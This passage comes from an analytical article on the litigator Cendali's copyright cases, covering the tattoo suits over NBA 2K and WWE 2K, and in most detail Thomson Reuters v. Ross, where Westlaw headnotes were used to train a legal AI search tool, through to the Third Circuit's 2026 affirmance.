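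The parties settled before the judge ruled on any of this. The court issued a permanent injunction, and Audible agreed to get permission before offering captions for works by members of the publishers' trade association, according to Kirkland & Ellis. The publishers got what they needed in practice, but the case sets no precedent on whether a machine-made transcript of a licensed recording can be fair use. Under the reasoning in *TVEyes*, Audible would have had difficulty with the third fair use factor, because a listener who played a book to the end would have seen its full text.

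### Tattoos in video games

Cendali represented the defendants in the tattoo cases. Take-Two Interactive and its subsidiary 2K Games publish *NBA 2K*, a yearly basketball video game that realistically depicts real players, including their tattoos. Solid Oak Sketches, which had acquired exclusive licences to five tattoos on LeBron James, Kenyon Martin and Eric Bledsoe, sued both companies over three editions of the game.

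In 2018 Judge Laura Taylor Swain refused to end the case on the written claims alone, because she could not tell how visible the tattoos were during gameplay. Cendali's team then submitted video clips and evidence from four experts. Solid Oak offered almost no evidence in response, not even pictures of the designs, and in March 2020 Swain granted summary judgment against Solid Oak.

Judge Swain's first ground for her ruling in *Solid Oak Sketches, LLC v. 2K Games, Inc.* (2020), in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, was that the copying was *de minimis*, meaning too trivial to count as infringement. The game had more than 400 players to choose from, and only three had the tattoos at issue. When one of them appeared, his tattoos were at most 11% of their real size, out of focus and moving fast. In the clips, Swain could see only dark shading on the players' arms.

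Her second ground was an implied licence, which is permission a court infers from people's conduct without a written contract. The players had asked for the tattoos, and the tattooists inked them knowing that their clients appeared on television. Three of the tattooists gave declarations for the defence, saying they had meant the designs to become part of the players' likenesses. Each player could therefore let others depict him with his tattoos, and Take-Two had permission from the players and the NBA. Solid Oak acquired its rights later and could not revoke that permission.

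Swain also found fair use, with "all four factors" in Take-Two's favour, as quoted in Justia's *Federal Judge Grants Summary Judgment for 2K Games Inc*. The players wore the tattoos to express themselves, while the game showed them to depict the players accurately. She considered the designs more factual than expressive because they used common motifs such as flames and basketballs or were copied from photographs. The game had to copy each tattoo whole to look realistic. On the fourth factor, market harm, she found that nobody would buy the game instead of a tattoo and that no market existed for licensing tattoos to game makers.

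Jimmy Hayden, a Cleveland tattooist, brought a similar suit in Ohio over six tattoos on James, Danny Green and Tristan Thompson. Perzanowski (2023), writing in the *Minnesota Law Review*, called his allegations nearly indistinguishable from Solid Oak's, yet Judge Christopher Boyko left the same three defences to a jury. This may be partly because Solid Oak was a licensing company whose own tattooists contradicted it, while Hayden had inked the designs himself and could dispute claims about what he had intended.

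Before the trial, Cendali's team got the claims over four of the six tattoos dismissed because Hayden had knowingly put inaccurate information in his copyright registrations. On 19 April 2024 the jury took only 90 minutes to find that Take-Two had a licence for the other two, both on James. Cendali called the verdict important "for anyone who has ever gotten a tattoo", according to PC Gamer's *Tattoo artist behind LeBron James' ink loses lawsuit*. The jury decided only one of Take-Two's several defences, as Bloomberg Law's *LeBron Tattoo Artist Appeals Loss at NBA 2K Copyright Trial* (2024) reported, so the verdict added nothing to the law of fair use. Judge Boyko upheld the verdict that August. Hayden appealed but then dropped his lawsuits, according to Lerner David's *NBA 2K Maker Inks Victory For Use Of Body Art*.

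Take-Two lost a third case, in Illinois. Catherine Alexander had tattooed the wrestler Randy Orton, who appears in the company's *WWE 2K* games. In September 2022 a jury found that Take-Two had not proved fair use and awarded her $3,750, according to Chaturvedi's *Tattoo Trouble for Video Game Creators*. The trial judge let the verdict stand two years later. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Alexander v. Take-Two Interactive Software, Inc* (2024) explains that the game let users put Orton's tattoos on wrestlers they created, a use unrelated to depicting Orton. There was also evidence that Take-Two had altered other wrestlers' tattoos to avoid infringing them, suggesting that exact copying was avoidable. Factor 4 still favoured the company because Alexander had no evidence of market harm.

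Whether Cendali defended that case is unconfirmed. Her Kirkland & Ellis biography does not list it, but the biography also omits *Solid Oak*, which she won, so the omission is weak evidence that she wasn't involved. Goldman (2024), in *Videogame Maker Has Implied License to Depict Copyrighted Tattoos*, regards the Alexander verdict as an outlier and warns that, if it is right, anyone with a tattoo becomes "a walking liability" to people who want to depict them. That seems too pessimistic, given how much the design-your-own-wrestler feature hurt Take-Two's defense.

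### Arguing for owners and for users

When Cendali represents copyright owners, she tends to argue first that the defendant copied the work, and then that the defendant is a business and should pay for the material as other businesses do. She argued this against Obey, and Fox's case against TVEyes was much the same. When she defended Take-Two, she started with how little of the copyrighted material players see and with who had already given permission. She relies heavily on evidence in both roles. Fairey's testimony about why he chose the photograph helped the AP in roughly the same way that the blurry game clips helped Take-Two.

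The two sets of arguments conflict most over licensing markets. Fox had never licensed TVEyes, but the court inferred a market because TVEyes' customers were paying. Take-Two had never paid for a tattoo, and Swain took the lack of such deals as a sign that no market existed. A tattooist could fairly object that game makers go without licences because courts let them. The best answer is that TVEyes' customers were paying for the clips themselves, whereas a survey in *Solid Oak* indicated that nobody bought *NBA 2K* for the tattoos. This difference is real, but it depends on the product and would not help a defendant whose customers wanted the copied material.

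Her positions on creativity are also hard to reconcile. For the AP, she insisted that a news photograph of a real man was full of creative choices. In *Solid Oak*, it helped Take-Two that James's tattoo of a child reproduced a baby picture. The two positions can be reconciled because the tattooist had copied an image someone else composed, but an opponent could still use the first against the second.

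Cendali argued that Obey could not rely on Fairey's fair use defence, but Take-Two won with permission that came through the players. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a licence is permission that its holder may be able to pass on, while fair use depends on what each user does with the work.

Whether customers can see the copied material matters more for the AI cases. Visibility was central to *Solid Oak*, and in *TVEyes* Fox challenged only what customers could watch. But Oracle had sued over code that phone buyers never saw, and Thomson Reuters would also need to show that copying can infringe when customers never see the copied text.

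## Thomson Reuters v. Ross and her move into AI training disputes

Ross Intelligence's search engine answered legal questions with quotations from judicial opinions and never displayed Thomson Reuters's headnotes, which made the case against Ross harder. Thomson Reuters also had to show that it owned a copyright in the headnotes, because its editors had drawn them from the same public opinions.

Cendali had written about both problems decades earlier. In 1991 she published an article on fact compilations after the Supreme Court denied copyright to an ordinary telephone directory in *Feist v. Rural Telephone*, holding that a work needs a small amount of creativity and that effort alone is not enough. In 1993 she wrote about *Sega v. Accolade*. Accolade had copied Sega's code to learn how to make games that would run on Sega's console, and the federal appeals court for the western states held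 that this was fair use. Lawyers call this intermediate copying because it happens during a product's development and the copied material does not appear in the finished product. Cendali also wrote about software interfaces in 1994 and web scraping, the automated copying of websites, in 2014. She spoke on a panel about AI in 2023 and lectured at Columbia on litigating fair use in 2024.

Thomson Reuters sued Ross in Delaware in 2020. Cendali was representing Thomson Reuters by February 2025, when Judge Stephanos Bibas listed her among the company's lawyers in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc.* (2025).

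### How Ross used the headnotes

Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded Ross after entering a competition run by IBM. They wanted lawyers to be able to ask questions in plain language instead of searching by keyword. Ross had about ten million judicial opinions without Westlaw's additions, but its software still had to learn which passages answer which questions. Ross asked to license Westlaw's content for this, and Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor.

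Ross then bought about 25,000 training memos from LegalEase Solutions. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, which the writer had graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant. The software learned from the bad answers as well as the good ones. The writers had access to Westlaw and based thousands of the questions on its headnotes. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, wrote that the "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw's editors had linked to the headnote.

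The real headnotes are under seal, so Bibas made up an example from *Feist*, in which the Supreme Court explained that a work is original if its author created it independently and with at least a minimal degree of creativity. Bibas's imaginary headnote states this more briefly. His imaginary memo question begins "Does originality for copyright purposes mean" and then repeats the headnote almost word for word. LegalEase had told its writers not to paste headnotes straight into the memos, but rephrasing one as a question in this way changes the headnote very little.

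### Judge Bibas changes his mind

Bibas sits on the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, but he heard this case as a trial judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH et al v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2023), he found that the two sides still disputed many critical facts, and he largely denied summary judgment to both. At the time, he thought a headnote's originality depended on how much its wording overlapped with the opinion's. He also left the question of transformative use to a jury, relying on *Sega* and a similar case about Sony's PlayStation.

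As the August 2024 trial date approached, Bibas studied the material more closely, postponed the trial and invited new motions. On 11 February 2025, he acknowledged his error and reversed most of his earlier ruling.

Bibas now compared a headnote editor to a sculptor, who owns the sculpture because he chose what to cut away, even though nobody owns the block of marble. By this reasoning, even a headnote that quotes an opinion word for word is original, because the editor chose which words mattered. That is a generous reading of *Feist*, and Bibas did not rest the judgment on it. He granted summary judgment only where the memo question closely tracked the headnote and the headnote did not closely track the opinion.

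Thomson Reuters had accused Ross of copying 21,787 headnotes. Bibas ruled on 2,830 of them, for which Ross's own expert had reported that the memo questions closely resembled the headnotes and that the headnotes differed significantly from the opinions. Bibas compared them one by one and found that Ross had infringed 2,243, about a tenth of the number alleged. He left the others for a jury, along with the question of whether some of the 2,243 copyrights had expired.

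Bibas found that factor 2 favored Ross because headnotes are not very creative, and factor 3 because its customers never received them. He gave Thomson Reuters factors 1 and 4, which count for more. He admitted that the intermediate copying made factor 1 "much trickier", but distinguished *Sega* because Accolade had copied computer code and had to do so to reach the unprotected ideas inside, while Ross could have read the opinions and written its own questions. Under factor 4, he considered the existing market for legal research and a potential market for data to train legal AI, and found that Ross had not shown that its copying would leave either unharmed.

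The ruling quickly drew criticism. Authors Alliance, a group that favours broad access to knowledge, called it unpersuasive in the headline of *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025). In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), the law professor Matthew Sag complained that Bibas had barely engaged with the relevant case law, but he thought the finding on market harm might be reasonable because Ross had set out to replace Westlaw.

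Bibas granted both sides' request for an interlocutory appeal, which takes particular questions to a higher court before the case is over. He asked the Third Circuit to decide whether the headnotes and Westlaw's subject index were original and whether Ross's use was fair. Ross told the court that its use had "radically promoted scientific progress", according to Law360's *Westlaw Notes Uncopyrightable, AI Company Tells 3rd Circ* (2025). Means, Cendali and Simmons (2025) replied that November in *Page Proof Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellees*.

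The appeal attracted far more interest than a dispute with a defunct start-up normally would. *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, a page on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, lists ten outside briefs supporting Ross and about a dozen supporting Thomson Reuters. The blogger who wrote the page had joined a brief for Ross. Libraries, technology trade groups and some copyright professors backed Ross. Thomson Reuters had the support of record companies, book publishers, other professors and the big film studios, including Cendali's former client Warner Bros.

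### The argument of 11 June 2026

Cendali argued for Thomson Reuters in Philadelphia before Judges Restrepo, Montgomery-Reeves and Bove. Mark Davies of White & Case, arguing for Ross, spoke first and opened with *ASTM v. UpCodes*, the Third Circuit's April fair use decision on technical standards written into building codes. The court had already ordered extra briefs on that decision, of no more than seven pages each, according to the Third Circuit docket for *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH, et al v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026). Davies said *UpCodes* required the court to reverse Bibas's ruling. Restrepo interrupted within a minute to ask about market harm.

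The Third Circuit's *Transcript from the audio recording of the oral argument* (2026) shows that the next exchange was difficult for Davies. He argued that factor 4 protects the market for the copyrighted work, that the work here is the headnote, and that nobody buys headnotes. He agreed that Ross competed directly with Westlaw and called this "great" because copyright law is not meant to prevent competition.

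Cendali began with the same factor. She told the judges that Ross had the burden of proving that its copying did no market harm, citing *UpCodes*. She then described three kinds of harm anyway.

The first was substitution. Ross had run an advertisement telling lawyers to "Choose Ross or Westlaw", and she said its documents showed that it had taken customers from Westlaw. As for the lack of a market for headnotes, she said that people buy access to them by subscribing to Westlaw. Montgomery-Reeves offered her a helpful precedent, *Video Pipeline*. Disney did not sell its film trailers separately but used them to draw people to its website, and the Third Circuit still found that a company showing trailers online could harm Disney. Davies answered that Disney's rival had shown copied material to the public, which Ross never did. He also said that some customers had left Ross and gone back to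 Westlaw, and that Thomson Reuters had offered anecdotes and advertisements instead of the numbers it needed. When Bove reminded him that the burden was his, he asked how Ross could be expected to produce Westlaw's subscriber figures.

Davies had a point that Thomson Reuters offered thin evidence for a company that knows exactly who its subscribers are. But his side had the burden of proof, so the thin evidence mostly hurt his case, and Ross's marketing weakened it further.

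The second harm was to Thomson Reuters' exclusive use of its headnotes to train its own products. Cendali said the company had done this four years before Ross was founded. Davies replied that Westlaw's tool ran on a 2011 algorithm that led users from one headnote to another, not to passages in opinions. He considered this a different technology from Ross's neural networks, which learn patterns from examples. Bibas had treated whether Thomson Reuters used the headnotes in training as disputed and decided factor 4 without relying on it.

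The third harm Cendali argued was to a potential market for licensing headnotes as training data. She pointed out that other legal AI companies would find the headnotes useful, and that Ross had paid LegalEase when it couldn't get the material from Thomson Reuters. Davies called this circular, because every fair use would harm a market if a licensing market existed whenever the owner could have charged for a new use. This was his best answer of the morning. Ross's payments to LegalEase are weak evidence of such a market, because LegalEase was selling the work of writing memos and had no right to license the headnotes. A deal between Thomson Reuters and another AI developer would have been much stronger evidence.

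Cendali also asked the judges to consider what would happen if everyone copied as Ross had. Thomson Reuters would have little reason to keep hiring lawyers to write headnotes if each new rival could train on them for free. She complained that Ross had left this out of its opening brief.

### Purpose and the need to copy

On factor 1, Cendali argued that Ross and Thomson Reuters used the headnotes for the same purpose, to build a legal research platform. She called training "just a means to an end." Bove asked whether Ross had used the headnotes as a cheat sheet to opinions it could have read for itself, as her side claimed, or to develop a technology materially different from Westlaw's, as Ross claimed. She chose the first and told him to look at the finished product, which returned cases and quotations much as Westlaw does.

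Davies wanted the court to look at the training instead. He said Westlaw uses headnotes as an index, whereas Ross used them to teach a model how legal language works. Ross had trained on only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, yet it could answer questions on any legal subject. That is a real difference, since an index is no help on a topic it leaves out. But Bove repeatedly asked how Ross would have differed from Westlaw for a lawyer logging in, and Davies eventually said that "at some level, they're the same." The concession was damaging because *Warhol* had shifted the focus of factor 1 towards the purpose of the particular use.

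On the question of need, Cendali said Ross's own experts had admitted that the company could have analysed the opinions and written its own questions and answers. "They didn't need to copy us," she said. "They just wanted to." Davies had already told Montgomery-Reeves that Ross could have worked from the opinions. On rebuttal he argued that fair use does not strictly require necessity, only a legitimate purpose, and that start-ups have to move fast. Bove said that this sounded "very commercial."

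Bove asked Cendali about *Sega* and the Sony case, Ross's main authorities on intermediate copying, and she argued that both helped Thomson Reuters. The judges in *Sega* had said explicitly that copying at an early stage can infringe even if the final product does not. They excused Accolade because it could make compatible games only by copying the code and taking it apart. Davies read the same cases as statements of public policy in favour of anyone with a legitimate reason to study a work. Bove was not convinced. He said that Ross's employees could read judicial opinions, whereas people cannot read the kind of code that Accolade copied.

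He pressed Cendali harder on *Google v. Oracle*, which Oracle, her former client, had lost. He suggested that a headnote takes a Westlaw user to the right passage of a public opinion much as declaring code takes a programmer to the right routine. Cendali disagreed, saying that Ross had no need for compatibility and that headnotes were prose written by people who had analysed the law. Thomson Reuters, unlike Oracle, was also already in the market that its rival entered. Davies thought Ross's search engine should be treated like Android, which the Supreme Court had considered part of a distinct and more advanced market. The comparison worked better for Cendali, because Ross had advertised itself to Westlaw's customers as an alternative.

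Factors 2 and 3 took up less time. Cendali told the judges that two people asked to write headnotes for the same case would probably write different ones. Davies answered that Westlaw instructs its editors to follow the court's language. He had set a headnote beside the opinion it came from in his brief to prove this, but Bove noticed that the editor had picked three sentences out of a paragraph and condensed them. Davies said Thomson Reuters itself had highlighted this headnote as its best.

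Cendali openly disagreed with Bibas on one point, his decision that factor 3 favored Ross because customers never saw the headnotes. Bibas had taken that reasoning from the Google Books case. She said visibility mattered there because the court was asking whether people would read snippets instead of books. Ross had built its whole platform on Westlaw's editorial work, so she thought it didn't matter what customers saw. If courts generally accepted her argument, few companies that train AI on other people's work could win factor 3.

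The judges also asked Davies who should win if each side won two fair use factors, with factors 1 and 4 going to Thomson Reuters, and he said Ross. Cendali told them she had been doing this for a long time and knew of no case that had come out that way. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Hammer Ross Over Westlaw Rivalry in AI Copyright Case* (2026) reported that the panel was sceptical of Ross but also asked Cendali critical questions.

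### Keeping generative AI out of the case

Cendali did not ask the court to hold that AI training infringes copyright. She said Ross's product only found existing text and could not write a brief. She cited *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by authors against the maker of the chatbot Claude. The judge in that case found that training a generative model on books was transformative, but he agreed with Bibas that using one case-law search system to train a competing one was not. She concluded that a defendant "can't just say AI" and expect the same answer regardless of the facts.

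Cendali and her colleagues had been even more explicit in their written brief, where they said that "there may be factual circumstances where such copying is a fair use", as quoted in Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*. They asked the court not to rule on every way an AI company might use copyrighted work.

This approach was sensible because it let the judges rule for Thomson Reuters without settling the outcome for much larger companies, and it let her use *Bartz*, which the AI industry likes, as a precedent in her favour. The studios and record companies on her side probably liked it less, since they had more to gain from a broad ruling.

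Davies needed the case to look bigger, so he told the court that Ross had used the same fundamental technology as ChatGPT. He said Ross could have made its product generate answers but had chosen to quote judicial opinions so that it would not invent anything. Montgomery-Reeves replied, "But you don't," pointing out that the product did not generate answers.

### The ruling and the request for rehearing

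The Third Circuit affirmed on 29 September 2026. Writing for the panel, Judge Montgomery-Reeves held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use was not fair. She called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and stressed that Ross had hoped to compete directly with Thomson Reuters by using its material for a highly similar purpose. On appeal, Ross did not contest that LegalEase had copied headnotes or that Ross was responsible for LegalEase's actions. Ross also did not brief its challenge to the subject index, so the panel did not decide that question.

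The two groups that published the sharpest readings had both filed briefs in the appeal. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objected that the panel "gets merger wrong" and had done fair use a disservice. Merger is the rule that copyright does not protect an expression when there is hardly any other way to express the idea behind it. The objection has some force for headnotes that nearly repeat an opinion, since there are few accurate ways to state a rule of law in one sentence. It is weaker for the 2,243 headnotes in the judgment, which Bibas had picked because their wording differed from that of the opinions. That difference shows that there were at least two ways to make each point.

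On the other side, Kevin Madigan wrote *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. The group had been more careful while the appeal was pending, acknowledging in its *Amicus Briefs in ‘Thomson Reuters v. Ross’ Case* that Ross's technology differed from large language models. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that the judges also made a point of saying this was not a generative AI case, although copyright lawyers expected others to test the reasoning in pending lawsuits almost immediately.

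Madigan's warning is fair for some defendants. The panel emphasized direct competition and similar purpose, neither of which depends on how a program produces its answers, so a chatbot trained on headnotes and sold to lawyers as a replacement for Westlaw would face much the same problem. A company that trained a general chatbot on novels could more easily argue that it serves a different purpose. The ruling binds only the federal courts within the Third Circuit, and authors and publishers have brought many of the largest generative AI cases in New York and California.

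Ross got an extension until 3 November to seek rehearing, according to PayAuthors' *Third Circuit gives ROSS Intelligence until Nov. 3 to seek rehearing* (2026). It then sought rehearing en banc, by the full appeals court. Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* quotes Ross's lawyers as arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question".

The court refused on 2 December, according to *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (Faisal, 2026), a report on the technology site Paktechstan. Ross had said in October that it intended to go to the Supreme Court, and its lawyer Yaira Dubin of Gibson Dunn repeated this after the refusal. Ross had not filed its petition as of Faisal's report on 3 December. The justices take few of the cases they are offered. If they decline this one, the trial court in Delaware will still have to deal with the remaining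 headnotes and damages, more than five years after Ross went out of business.
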